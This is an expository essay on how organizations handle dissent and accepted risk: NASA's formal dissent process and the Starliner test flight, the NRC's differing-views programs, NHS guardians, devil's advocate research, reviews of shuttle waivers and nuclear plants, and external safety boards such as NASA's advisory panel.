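NASA set up a safety reporting system after Challenger and a broader process for settling disagreements after Columbia. The current version is in NASA's *NPR 7120.5F*, the agency's rules for managing spaceflight projects. A team member who disagrees with a decision can either support it anyway or raise a formal dissent. Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023), in *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, a seminar at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, explained how a case begins there. In outline, the process works like this:

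1. The dissenter takes the matter to the technical authority for the subject. At Goddard, an engineering concern goes to a senior engineer on the project or the head of the dissenter's branch, and a safety concern goes to the safety staff.
2. If discussion fails, the dissenter asks for a formal dissent and puts the case in writing.
3. The two sides write a joint paper that sets out the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, the likely consequences, and what each recommends. A representative of each side has to approve it.
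4. They send the paper to the next level of management and notify the level above that. In an urgent case they can present it orally and write it up afterwards.
5. Management decides and gives a written decision to the dissenter and the notified managers. The decision becomes part of the project's record.
6. A dissenter who is dissatisfied with the outcome or the handling can appeal one level at a time, as far as NASA's administrator.

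The joint paper is probably the best feature of this design. A dissenter who has to approve the paper can refuse a cut like the one that removed the temperature concern from the O-ring analysis before Challenger. Notifying a second level of management also makes it harder for one manager to stall the case, although the rules set no deadline in days.

The technical authorities run this process, and Hyde and his colleagues described two of their duties that may conflict. Before anyone files a dissent, the technical authority looks for people who disagree and tries to settle the matter informally. Afterward, the same official guides the dissenter through the appeals and must treat them fairly. An engineer who has been talked out of one objection may doubt that the official is neutral. NASA's rules also require a program manager to agree to the appointment of the program's engineering technical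 authority.

In 2020 a NASA team proposed letting each field center settle dissents itself. The agency's leaders refused because employees would no longer have been able to take a dissent to the administrator. They did let center directors send urgent cases directly to headquarters, and they told each center to keep a list of its dissents and how far up the agency each had gone. Such lists could show how often engineers file dissents and how often they win, but NASA has published far less about its cases than the NRC has.

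The same reform changed the name from "Dissenting Opinion" to "Formal Dissent". NASA (2020) explained that "opinion" implied a dissent could rest on something other than data, and told staff that vague opposition would not be enough. This saves managers from answering every hunch, but it poorly serves engineers whose complaint is that the data are missing, like those who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing. For their dissent to count under a process like NASA's, managers would have to accept "we have not looked" as a clear rationale, which a manager in a hurry might not do.

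The presenters at the Goddard seminar also complained of "churn", meaning a dispute that drags on and distracts a project. In their experience, the most common cause was that a program had accepted a risk and people still strongly disagreed, but nobody had filed a formal dissent to force a resolution. Some of these people may have thought the issue too small to escalate, and others may have expected to lose or to suffer for it later. A low number of formal dissents is therefore weak evidence that engineers agree with their managers.

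NASA's dissent process is built for decisions within programs and projects. In July 2025, more than 280 current and former NASA employees objected, in a letter to the interim administrator, to what they called "rapid and wasteful changes" at the agency. Flying magazine reported that the letter represented their formal dissent. The policies they opposed came from the White House, which is above the highest level an appeal within NASA can reach.

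### The nuclear regulator's two processes

The NRC created its Differing Professional Opinion process in 1980, a year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and added the Non-Concurrence Process in 2006. Staff use non-concurrence to object to a draft and a differing professional opinion to challenge a position the agency has already adopted. They can also raise a concern informally or take it to any manager under an open-door policy, and the agency expects them to try to settle disagreements that way before filing.

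Non-concurrence is part of how the agency approves documents. A draft inspection report, for example, goes to a series of reviewers, who each sign a block to approve it. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC*, a reviewer dissatisfied with how colleagues resolved an objection can record a non-concurrence and fill out a form, which triggers a formal written response. Every reviewer has to take a position because each has a signature block. If the objection is rejected, the employee can still file a differing professional opinion once the agency issues the document.

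The second process takes more work. The directive that the NRC (2023) issued opens it to employees and contractors, on technical, legal or policy questions related to the agency's mission. A case goes through these steps:

1. The submitter sends a form to the program manager for differing views, usually after informal discussion has failed. The program manager checks that the issue qualifies and may arrange a meeting to try to settle it quickly.
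2. If the dispute continues, it goes to an office director, a regional administrator or one of their deputies, who will make the decision.
3. A panel of at least three people examines the issue. Where possible, panelists have relevant expertise and come from outside the chains of command involved, and one is supposed to come from a list the submitter provides.
4. The panel writes a summary of the issues for everyone to agree on, then reads documents, interviews staff and writes a report.
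5. The official considers the report, decides, and explains the decision to the submitter.
6. An employee can appeal to the agency's top career official or, for some offices, to the commissioners. A contractor cannot appeal.

The panel, whose members did not make the original decision, reviews the dissent but can only advise. The deciding official can reject its findings but must explain the decision. Dissenters can also ask the NRC to publish the case file, with or without their names, so that outsiders can judge the explanation.

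From 2010 to 2018, employees averaged almost 15 non-concurrences and a little over three differing professional opinions a year. *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (Nuclear News, March 2026) reported that the two together now came to about ten cases a year or fewer. The regulator makes thousands of decisions a year, so staff formally dissent from very few of them. The apparent fall since the 2010s could mean that staff settle more disputes informally, or that fewer think filing is worth the trouble.

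Surveys of the people who filed are not encouraging. In one, according to POGO, every respondent reported at least some negative consequence from using the process. Some may only have been treated coolly, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. But other employees will hear about their experience, and the NRC's enforcement office has acknowledged that "perception is as important as reality" when it comes to reprisal.

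As early as 2000, an audit by the NRC Office of the Inspector General, *Review of NRC’s Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*, found that people did not see the process as an effective way to resolve professional differences. The auditors attributed this to inconsistent methods among the agency's offices. Most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, longer than the recommended 120. Even so, 89 percent of the submitters who answered a 2013 survey thought their panel had been timely, and in 2018 most dissenters cared more about whether the processes worked than about how long they took.

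The NRC has nevertheless made speed the aim of its latest reform. The ADVANCE Act, a law on nuclear regulation, requires it to keep a dissent's effect on decisions and schedules in proportion to the issue's safety significance. In March 2026 the NRC cut its target for a non-concurrence to 11–15 business days, from a historical 59. The target for a differing professional opinion fell from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Staff assigned to a case will now work on nothing else until they finish, and a new screening tool ranks each case by safety significance to set how much effort it gets.

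Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that many past disputes had not been very significant for safety and that the changes would not make reviews less thorough. Two pilot cases took an average of 7.5 business days. Both were non-concurrences, so they are weak evidence of whether a panel can investigate an established position in three or four weeks.

Assigning people to a case full time is an obvious improvement, because much of the old delay came from adding reviews to their normal jobs. The screening tool is harder to assess. The dissenter and the managers may disagree about how dangerous a problem is, and a low initial ranking would mean a lighter review of that very question. Letting the dissenter challenge the ranking would reduce this risk.

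A filed disagreement can at least reach the people at the top. In a recent paper to the commissioners on reducing routine reactor inspections, NRC staff disclosed that they had considered a non-concurrence about how inspectors decide whether a problem is more than minor. In March 2026 the commissioners approved a staff proposal on these inspections, apparently the same one, and gave directions for revising that screening, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). It is unclear from this whether the dissenter changed anyone's mind.

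### Starliner

NASA's process had its most public test during the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule. Starliner launched on June 5, 2024, carrying Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station for a planned stay of 8 to 14 days. As it approached the station, five thrusters failed and the capsule could no longer move forward. The team recovered four of them, and the capsule docked. NASA then had to decide whether the astronauts should ride home in it.

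Engineers spent the summer testing thrusters in orbit and on the ground. They found that heat made a Teflon part swell and block the flow of propellant, but they could not predict how much use would make a thruster lose power on the way down. On August 24 NASA's leaders decided to bring Starliner back without its crew. It landed safely two weeks later, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

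Formal dissent appears to have played no part in that decision. Rumors of formal dissents circulated in August 2024, but The Space Review's *Whither Starliner* (2024) reported that officials said at a briefing there was no consensus yet to dissent from. Russ DeLoach, NASA's safety chief, said most people wanted more data. He also said he had been focused on "combating organizational silence" and accepted that this might slow the agency down. Officials later described the final decision as unanimous.

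NASA's process applies once someone has made a decision. For most of the summer nobody had decided how the crew would return, so people who thought the capsule was unsafe had to argue their case in meetings. NASA commissioned an independent investigation in February 2025 and released its report a year later. The investigators interviewed 66 people, from line engineers to senior managers, and found that these meetings had gone badly.

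According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, technical teams said they had too little time to study the data. The mission management team published no agendas, so people felt they had to attend every meeting in case it settled the crew's return. Some interviewees thought managers at Boeing and in NASA's commercial crew program were lobbying for Starliner, and one compared opposing them to "pushing a rock uphill". Others remembered yelling. Steve Stich, the NASA program manager, had told reporters in 2024 that the discussions were tense but he would not call them heated.

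Some also felt that NASA had to prove Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe. Columbia's engineers had faced the same reversal 21 years earlier. Starliner's engineers did not fully understand the fault, and if objectors have to supply proof, that kind of uncertainty counts in favor of flying. NASA's leaders ultimately treated the uncertainty as a reason not to put the crew aboard.

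The investigators identified three root causes, all of them organizational:

- NASA had taken a hands-off approach early in the commercial crew program and did not learn enough about the spacecraft to accept it as a service.
- Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate during design, which left thrusters operating outside the conditions they were qualified for.
- The program's culture put such value on having two companies able to fly astronauts that it accepted more risk.

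A dissent channel could not have fixed the first two, because an engineer who lacks information about a contractor's design may not know there is anything to object to. The third concerns what happens to objections once people raise them. Witnesses routinely said they believed the program's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. The schedule added pressure too, because the program spent 41 months of the five years before the flight within six months of a planned launch date.

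The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel pointed out that NASA did not declare Starliner's thruster failures a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" during the flight. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* quotes Charlie Precourt, a panel member and former astronaut, as saying that other NASA offices involved in the decision did not agree, and that many staff believed the sole aim was to find a way to bring the crew home on Starliner. The panel concluded that a declaration would have moved responsibility for the investigation to NASA's safety office and made clear who had authority over the crew's return.

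NASA had good grounds to declare a mishap. Its most serious category, Type A, covers an unexpected loss of controlled flight as well as damage above $2 million. The agency finally applied it in February 2026, and its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the cost had exceeded the threshold a hundredfold, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). An automatic trigger would have helped. If losing control of a crewed spacecraft always counted as a mishap until the safety office ruled otherwise, no manager would have had to face the embarrassment of declaring one.

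The Starliner flight was both a success and a failure as a test of dissent. When NASA decided how to bring the crew home, it listened to people who doubted the capsule and took the cautious course, despite the drawbacks for itself and Boeing. Starliner's return without a crew gave that caution some support. A thruster on the crew module failed during the descent, and investigators found that losing its one remaining backup would have killed anyone aboard. That thruster had a different design from those in dispute, so its failure does not prove the objectors' specific argument. NASA also had an unusually good alternative, since the astronauts could wait on the station for another company's spacecraft. Columbia's crew had no such refuge, and managers can heed dissent more easily when they have another safe option.

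The failure came before launch, when NASA agreed to fly people on Starliner without establishing whether its thrusters could withstand the heat. The thrusters had malfunctioned on both earlier flights, in 2019 and 2022, which carried no crew. Isaacman said the investigations of those flights often stopped short of the cause, applied a fix, or accepted the problem as an "unexplained anomaly". This looks like the drift that came before both shuttle accidents. If anyone formally dissented from the decision to fly a crew, the dissent did not prevent the launch.

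Isaacman said the leadership failures during the flight extended to the administrator at the time, who had not stepped in to refocus the teams. The right to appeal to an administrator is less useful when the administrator does not intervene. The report made 61 recommendations, according to Byrne (2026), and Isaacman promised that NASA would not fly another crew on Starliner until it had corrected the technical causes and implemented the appropriate recommendations.

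### Guardians in England's health service

Staff in England's National Health Service (NHS) can take concerns to a Freedom to Speak Up guardian as well as follow a procedure. After a scandal over neglected patients at Stafford Hospital, Robert Francis (2015) recommended in *Freedom to Speak Up* that every NHS organization appoint someone to whom staff could safely bring concerns. Guardians help staff get a concern to the right manager and check that someone responds, but they do not decide who is right. A National Guardian's Office, set up in 2016, trained them and collected figures on their work.

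Staff use the guardians far more than American officials use their dissent channels. The national office counted about 20,000 cases in 2020–21 and more than 32,000 in 2023–24. Fewer than one in five of the 2023–24 cases involved patient safety, and a larger share concerned how colleagues behaved. Staff evidently tell an approachable person many things they would not put in a formal dissent. Some of these concerns may affect safety indirectly, since a nurse who is afraid of a surgeon may not point out the surgeon's mistake.

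In the annual NHS Staff Survey, the share of staff who said they felt safe speaking up about anything that concerned them fell from about 66 percent in 2020 to about 62 percent in 2023. Only about half were confident that their organization would address a concern. The pandemic and staff shortages may explain some of the decline, and confidence might have fallen further without guardians. Still, the number of cases grew while confidence did not, so growth in cases does not show that staff trust how their organization will respond.

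In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended abolishing the separate national office and moving its functions elsewhere, and the government accepted. Guardians were to remain in hospitals, employed by the organizations whose managers they may have to challenge. Losing a national body with no stake in local disputes could leave them more exposed.

### Assigned and genuine dissent

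A manager who hears no objections may appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the group. This seems to protect the critic from reprisal, because everyone knows the critic is playing a part. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether a devil's advocate works as well as someone who really disagrees.

In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers had small groups discuss a problem. In some groups, one member genuinely held a minority view. In others, the experimenters assigned a member to argue the same view, in three versions that differed in what the group knew about the advocate's own opinion. People who had faced the genuine dissenter came up with more and better solutions than people who had faced any version of the devil's advocate. In a related experiment published the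 same year, Nemeth and her colleagues found that a devil's advocate tended to prompt people to think of more reasons for the view they already held.

A likely explanation is that people take an argument more seriously when the speaker believes it and risks something by making it. If so, removing the risk also removes part of the effect. The experiments were short laboratory discussions, and they measured how people thought rather than whether an engineering decision turned out well. They do not rule out that an assigned critic with time and data, such as a team told to find faults in a design, could discover a problem everyone else missed.

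Nemeth's results suggest that it is better to ask people what they actually think than to tell one of them to disagree. The NRC's signature block does this with little extra work, since each reviewer must either approve the draft or withhold approval. A chair can do something similar in a meeting by asking every engineer for a judgment before giving his own.

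## Reviewing accepted risk against a fixed standard

A dissent channel works only if someone is worried enough to object. Many accepted risks no longer worry anyone, because the people who approved them have moved on and nothing has gone wrong since. A periodic review brings each of these risks back to a decision-maker on a set date, whether or not anyone has objected.

### How a review works

In outline, the reviewers do the following:

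1. List every waiver and accepted risk, including the informal ones that people no longer write down.
2. Give each one an owner and an expiry date.
3. Find out why engineers wrote the original requirement and why managers relaxed it.
4. Add what anyone has learned since, from this equipment or from similar equipment elsewhere.
5. Judge each risk alone, and then judge them all together.
6. Restore the requirement, renew the waiver until a new date, or stop the operation.

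A waiver with an expiry date lapses unless someone makes the case for it again, whereas a waiver without one stays in force until someone makes the considerable effort to remove it. NASA's shuttle waivers often had no expiry date. Kelly (2005), in *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, reported that most of those in force in 2003 dated from a purge after the Challenger accident.

NASA checked its waivers before launches. In *Implementation of the Recommendations*, written after Challenger, it promised a computer system that would confirm before each flight that engineers had either closed every problem or obtained a waiver for it. But this check only establishes that a waiver exists, so a ten-year-old waiver passes as easily as a new one.

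Recovering the original reason means going back to the evidence, because the written justification may be poor. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board quoted a 1988 committee that found NASA's reasons for keeping critical parts seemed biased toward proving the design safe, and sometimes ignored significant evidence to the contrary. Re-examining the evidence exposed a problem with the bolt catchers on the shuttle's boosters. They were supposed to trap pieces of the bolts that released the boosters, and had to have a safety margin of 1.4. According to the Columbia findings published by Spaceflight Now, NASA had certified them by extrapolating from an analysis of similar but not identical parts, and nobody had tested the flight hardware. When the investigators had a small sample tested, it did not have the required margin.

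New knowledge can also change which risks look important, so reviewers who only recheck the hazards already on their list can miss the largest one. In 2003 NASA's shuttle risk assessment included orbital debris for the first time, and *Debris is Shuttle's Biggest Threat* reported that debris accounted for about half of the estimated risk of disaster.

Judging risks together matters because small ones add up. Suppose 500 waivers each add an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster to every flight. Each one looks negligible, but together they add a chance of about 1 in 200.

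Accepted risks are often not independent, and the total risk can then be higher than if they were. Boyer (2017), in the NASA training workshop *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, described two valves that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and cause trouble only if both fail. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1 in a million. If 4.7 percent of failures come from a cause that disables both valves, such as a shared design error, the chance rises to about 48 in a million. Someone who reviews each valve's waiver separately, counting the other valve as a backup each time, would miss this increase.

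Since 2001 the shuttle program had not required its contractor to analyze hazards across the whole vehicle. Boeing studied each subsystem separately, and the Columbia investigators found that nobody in the program's management was responsible for combining the results to assess total risk.

The last step works only if stopping is a real possibility. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* concluded that NASA should set some launch criteria that nobody can waive. If one of those few criteria were not met, reviewers would have to restore compliance or halt the operation, because they could not renew a waiver.

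### The same record against two yardsticks

Reviewers' most important choice is what to compare the present state with. A chemical plant, for example, might have an emergency cooling pump that the original standard requires to reach full flow within 10 seconds. Engineers calculated that the vessel would suffer damage after 15 seconds, and they wanted a 5-second margin. The pump slows as it ages. One group of reviewers accepts any result no more than 10 percent slower than last year's, while another compares each result with the original 10 seconds.

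| Year | Time to full flow | Slower than last year by | Judged against last year's practice | Slower than the original standard by | Margin left before damage | Judged against the original standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 s | 8% | Accept | 8% | 4.2 s | Repair or justify |
| 2 | 11.6 s | 7% | Accept | 16% | 3.4 s | Repair or justify |
| 3 | 12.5 s | 8% | Accept | 25% | 2.5 s | Repair or justify |
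| 4 | 13.4 s | 7% | Accept | 34% | 1.6 s | Repair or justify |
| 5 | 14.4 s | 7% | Accept | 44% | 0.6 s | Repair or justify |

Both groups have the same measurements, and their arithmetic is correct. If the pump slows by another 7.5 percent in year 6, it will take about 15.5 seconds to start, which is too late to prevent damage. The reviewers who compare that time only with last year's figure will still accept it.

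People using the original standard could still decide to run the plant in year 1. They might have good reason to think 10.8 seconds is safe enough until a new pump arrives. But they would have to state that reason, and in year 2 they would have to defend an excess of 16 percent and a margin that had shrunk from 5 seconds to 3.4. They would also know why the limit was 10 seconds, without which they could not tell how much margin is left.

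A review that compares current practice with last year's can be worse than no review. Once reviewers sign off on a previously unexamined lapse, such as a slow pump, the next reviewers start from the approved figure. A manager who sees five favorable reviews in a row will reasonably feel reassured, even though the reviews have approved the drift.

The shuttle program often used this kind of comparison. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found many hazard reports that rested on subjective judgments, such as "based on experience from previous flights this hazard is an 'Accepted Risk.'" The records of that experience were also incomplete, because NASA entered foam strikes in its main problem database only when managers had declared them In-Flight Anomalies. Anyone who searched the database would have underestimated how often foam came off.

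### The shuttle's waivers

When Columbia was lost, the program's list of critical items tracked 5,396 hazards. The Columbia investigators put 4,222 of these in the most serious category, and the 3,233 waivers mentioned earlier covered about 77 percent of that category. Over 1,160 of those waivers had gone unreviewed for ten years.

NASA's policy was against flying with items of this kind at all, so a part that engineers could not redesign or replace needed a waiver even if it had always worked. Many of the waivers therefore recorded an unavoidable feature of the design rather than a broken part. The problem was that they were on the same list as real defects. The database was so hard to use that only experts could get much out of its waiver section, and the investigators doubted that anyone could manage risk with more than 3,200 waivers.

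After the accident, NASA reviewed every known violation of the shuttle's engineering and safety requirements. Kelly reported that the two-year review cut the number of waivers of all kinds from nearly 6,000 to about 500. Hundreds of the original waivers covered parts that no longer flew. Others covered equipment that engineers had since redesigned, and some were duplicates, because a single type of problem could generate hundreds of waivers.

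Deleting the waivers let managers see the ones that mattered, which is how Wayne Hale, the program's deputy manager, described the benefit. It did not make the shuttle 90 percent safer, because removing a waiver for a part that no longer flies does not change the vehicle. When the total was announced, NASA could not yet say how many of the remaining 500 waivers concerned the most critical systems.

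NASA was also reviewing the risks it would accept on the next flight, but against a less clear standard. NASA (2005) described an established order of preference: engineers first try to design a hazard out, then reduce it, then control it, and managers accept only the risk that remains. But the agency also wrote that it had chosen to assess the risk with whatever capabilities it could have ready for the 2005 launch windows, and acknowledged that more time and money might achieve more. Such a review lets the schedule influence which risks count as acceptable.

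Even so, the review did delay a launch. A board found that ice might form on part of a propellant line and break off, and unanimously judged the risk unacceptable. NASA postponed the flight to July 2005 and installed a heater.

The flight went ahead that month, and the tank again shed several unexpectedly large pieces of foam, though late enough in the ascent to pose little danger to the orbiter. NASA (2007) attributed the loss from one foam ramp to a failure mechanism that nobody had recognized, and the agency removed that ramp before the next flight. A thorough two-year review of the known hazards had missed this mechanism, which is a reason to repeat reviews and to update them after each unexpected event.

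The Columbia investigators also recommended a more demanding review. Before flying the shuttle beyond 2010, NASA would have to recertify it by proving again that its materials, components and systems were fit for service. Under the recommendations, as published by Spaceflight Now, the independent technical authority would approve the terms of the recertification, so the shuttle program could not set them itself. In 2004 President George W. Bush decided to retire the shuttle by 2010, which removed most of the reason for recertifying it, although the last flight took place in July 2011. The shuttle's record therefore cannot show whether an agency would ground a vehicle it depended on if that vehicle failed recertification.

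### What the early flights were really like

In an unusual exercise, NASA later estimated how much risk it had been taking at important points in the shuttle program's history. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) based these estimates on the agency's latest risk model, which drew on 30 years of flights.

To build a model of this type, analysts list the ways an accident could begin, such as a leak or an engine fault. They trace what would have to go wrong next for the crew to die, estimate a probability for each step, and combine the results. To estimate the risk of an earlier flight, they start with the model of the shuttle as it flew at the end of the program and undo the design and operating changes one at a time, working backward.

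Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) report in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* that the method gave a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew on the first flight, in 1981. A Florida Today account carried by collectSPACE gave slightly different figures, 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, ending with the one that destroyed Challenger. The table compares these results with what people believed at the time.

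| Estimate | Chance of losing the shuttle and crew on one flight |
|---|---|
| NASA managers, early 1980s | 1 in 100,000 |
| NASA engineers, early 1980s | About 1 in 100 |
| Early analysis by Wiggins | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Early analysis by Weatherwax | 1 in 35 |
| Recalculated, first flight | 1 in 12 |
| Recalculated, flights just before Challenger's loss | 1 in 10 |

The managers' figure was wrong by a factor of about 10,000, partly because NASA had stopped doing risk analysis. The NASA paper *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* traces that decision to the Apollo program, when the risk estimates were disturbingly high and the agency stopped making them to avoid alarming the public.

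Successful flights could not have corrected the error quickly. NASA flew 24 shuttle missions safely before it lost Challenger. If each flight had a 1 in 10 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 8 percent, which is unlikely but not remarkable. Those flights were therefore far too few to show that the risk was near 1 in 100,000.

The model has the benefit of hindsight. It includes what engineers learned from both accidents, and nobody reviewing the shuttle in 1985 could have known all of it. Benjamin and colleagues tried to allow for this by removing what the accidents had revealed. They concluded that the real risk before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed study at the time would have found, which implies that the study would have put the risk at roughly 1 in 50. That is too optimistic, but it is 2,000 times the figure that managers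 believed, so they could have avoided most of their error without hindsight. The estimates are imprecise because they depend on many judgments about rare failures.

Hamlin's other finding, that the shuttle's risk changed unevenly, bears on how often to review it. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the largest dangers, and then fell in steps after the accidents. Engineers often expect a machine to become steadily safer as they fix its early faults. The shuttle's risk also rose in the late 1990s, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the tank, to comply with a federal directive, and debris strikes increased. By the later estimate, this raised the total risk by about 80 percent.

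NASA thought things were going well at the time. In September 2001, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recounted, senior NASA official William Readdy testified that the shuttle's risk had fallen by more than a factor of five. A review after the foam change might have found the new danger if the reviewers had looked at the tank and orbiter together.

### Ten-year reviews of nuclear plants

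Many countries require a review of this kind for nuclear power plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, recommends a periodic safety review about every ten years for as long as a plant operates. European Union law has required one at least that often since 2014.

Under the IAEA's 2013 guide, the operator agrees the scope and standards with the national regulator. The operator's staff then examine 14 subjects, including the plant's design, the actual condition of its equipment, aging, outside hazards such as floods, safety culture and the experience of other plants. They record where the plant falls short and consider all the shortcomings together, including how they might interact. The operator proposes improvements with a timetable, and the regulator decides whether the plant may continue to run and on what conditions.

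The guide gives several reasons for choosing ten years. Within that time, standards and scientific knowledge are likely to change, equipment ages, and experienced staff leave. Many small modifications may also have combined to make the plant less safe, even though engineers approved each one.

These reviews compare a plant with today's standards, which are often stricter than those it was built to meet. This comparison can reveal weaknesses in the plant's original license as well as drift from it, whereas checking against the license alone would reveal only the drift. Old plants cannot always meet new rules, so regulators generally ask for whatever improvements are reasonably practicable. Operators can therefore argue that an improvement would be too expensive, but they must first admit that the plant falls short of the standard.

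France offers the clearest examples of physical changes. In 2011 its regulator allowed the first reactor at Fessenheim to run for another ten years only if the operator, EDF, thickened the concrete base beneath it, so that a molten core would take longer to burn through. EDF did the work in 2013. In the fourth round of reviews of France's oldest operating group of reactors, which took them past 40 years, the regulator aimed to bring their safety closer to that of a much newer design. In 2021 it made their continued operation conditional on a long list of improvements.

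Japan's nuclear operators also carried out ten-year reviews, but the rules did not require them to reassess natural hazards, so a review could take place on time and still miss the main danger. In 2008 the Tokyo Electric Power Company made a trial calculation in which a tsunami at its Fukushima Daiichi plant reached more than 15 meters, far above the height the plant could withstand. The company asked for more study, and had not built new defenses when a tsunami flooded the plant in March 2011 and three reactors melted down. The IAEA's 2015 report on the accident listed periodic safety reviews and the reassessment of hazards among the areas where Japan had fallen short of international practice.

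It is hard to measure how much accident risk these reviews have removed. Core-melt accidents are too rare to compare countries usefully, and operators would presumably have made some of the improvements anyway. There is better evidence that old estimates need updating. Benjamin and colleagues counted three core-melt accidents at commercial reactors in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 5,000. The best-known early study, from the 1970s, had predicted one per 20,000 for American plants. Two of the three accidents, at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, involved causes that the study's methods did not cover.

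### Why the United States does it differently

The United States does not require ten-year reviews. The NRC licenses a plant for 40 years and can renew the license for 20 years at a time. Under its renewal rule, the NRC assumes that ordinary regulation keeps each plant's licensed design acceptably safe, so the renewal review concentrates on aging.

The NRC argues that it achieves the same end continuously. Its inspectors work at every plant, it circulates lessons from incidents, and it can order changes at any time. This argument has some merit, because a dangerous fault should not have to wait for the next scheduled review. The agency also wants to give owners stable requirements. Under its backfit rule, it must generally show that a new requirement would substantially increase safety and that the benefit justifies the cost, unless the change is needed for adequate protection of the public.

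The NRC's approach is weak because it tends to consider changes one by one. A plant may fall short of modern standards in 20 ways, none of which justifies an order on its own, and nobody has to judge them together. In 1977 the agency began a broader assessment of some of the oldest plants against the standards of the day, but it did not make such assessments a recurring requirement.

After Fukushima, an NRC task force recommended in 2011 that plants confirm their earthquake and flood hazards every ten years. The agency instead set up a process for its own staff to assess new information as it arrives. It also ordered a one-time reassessment using modern methods, which showed that most sites faced at least one flooding hazard greater than they were designed for. The NRC's staff then proposed a rule that would have required plants to protect their emergency equipment against the reassessed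 hazards. In 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement. The majority considered the plants adequately protected already and preferred to handle any further needs plant by plant.

Both sides in that vote had the same updated hazard information but disagreed about who had the burden of proof. In a periodic safety review, the operator has to justify leaving a gap open, while under the American rule the regulator usually has to justify closing it.

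### What reviews cost

A serious review takes a lot of skilled work. NASA took two years to review the shuttle's waivers, and a nuclear review can occupy specialists for about three years. The reviewers are often people who would otherwise be fixing equipment. An organization can save some effort by ranking waivers by the harm they could cause and checking the minor ones quickly. The ranking also needs checking, because drift can affect how serious a problem looks.

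Having many waivers to review also encourages box-ticking. If several hundred expire in the same month, their owners will be tempted to copy last year's reasons and change the date. Staggering the expiry dates helps, and so does asking for something they can't copy, such as a new measurement or the judgment of an engineer who did not approve the waiver last time. Removing obsolete entries first, as NASA eventually did, keeps reviewers from wasting time on parts that no longer exist.

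The hardest problem is that the fixed standard may be wrong. Keeping a limit that good tests have shown to be too strict wastes money, but a limit can also be too loose. Fukushima Daiichi's original tsunami standard was far too low, and a review that only confirmed compliance with it would have found nothing wrong.

Reviewers therefore need to be able to change the standard, which could allow the drift they are supposed to catch. In the pump example, a manager in year 5 could propose a new limit of 15 seconds and present it as a correction. The best protection is to check the proposal against the recovered reason for the old limit. A 15-second limit is sensible if new tests show that the vessel can survive for 30 seconds without cooling. But the limit should stay at 10 seconds if the only new evidence is that the pump has been slow for five years and nobody has needed it, because that shows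 nothing about the vessel.

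## Placing a safety board outside the organization

Reviewers who are allowed to correct a standard can also loosen it, and few of their colleagues can object. An external safety board can object, but its effect depends on how its founders set it up.

### Choices in setting up a board

The organization under review often chooses the board's members and pays for their work, so it can punish criticism by replacing members or cutting the board's budget. Fixed terms reduce this danger, and so does funding from many sources, because no single funder can then close the board.

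The members also need access to more than briefings, which contain only what managers chose to present. To find a problem that managers have missed or played down, members have to read raw records, talk to junior staff in private and look at the equipment, and they usually need skilled staff of their own to do this.

Most boards can only advise. One argument for this limit is that members who share in decisions may become reluctant to criticize them later. But managers can ignore advice. In 2002 a task force on contracting out shuttle operations suggested giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" needed to certify a launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the scheme imperfect but agreed that an independent body should be able to halt flight preparations. A middle course between advising and deciding is for an insurer, a regulator or a group of peers to act on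 what the board finds.

Publishing the findings makes them harder to ignore, but employees may speak less freely if they expect to be quoted publicly. Founders also have to decide how long the board will last. A temporary board can attract eminent people who don't need to stay on good terms with anyone, but drift takes years and may resume after the board has disbanded. Permanent members can keep watching for drift, though they may get used to what they see.

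### NASA's advisory panel

Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel in 1968, after the Apollo 1 fire. Under the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, the panel has up to nine members, who serve six-year terms, and no more than four may work for NASA. The panel advises the agency's Administrator and Congress on hazards, the adequacy of safety standards, and safety-related management and culture.

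NASA's Administrator appoints the panel's members. According to the *Charter of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel*, NASA also funds the panel, at an estimated $725,000 a year, and a NASA employee calls its meetings and approves its agendas. The charter expires every two years unless the Administrator renews it, although the law requires NASA to have a panel. The members can report an urgent finding immediately, but they cannot stop a launch.

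Their record before the loss of Columbia was mixed. In November 1996 they reviewed NASA's plan to hand most shuttle operations to one contractor and concluded that the streamlining had not created unacceptable risks. NASA's own review team reached much harsher conclusions in 1999.

The panel became more worried as the shuttles aged. After it warned that they faced safety problems without a larger budget, NASA removed five of the panel's nine members and two consultants. Some of those removed believed the agency was suppressing their criticism, and Bernard Kauderer, a retired admiral, quit in protest, according to a New York Times report relayed by Dawn's *Dissenting aides were sacked by Nasa* (2003). NASA acknowledged forcing the advisers out but pointed to a change in the panel's charter.

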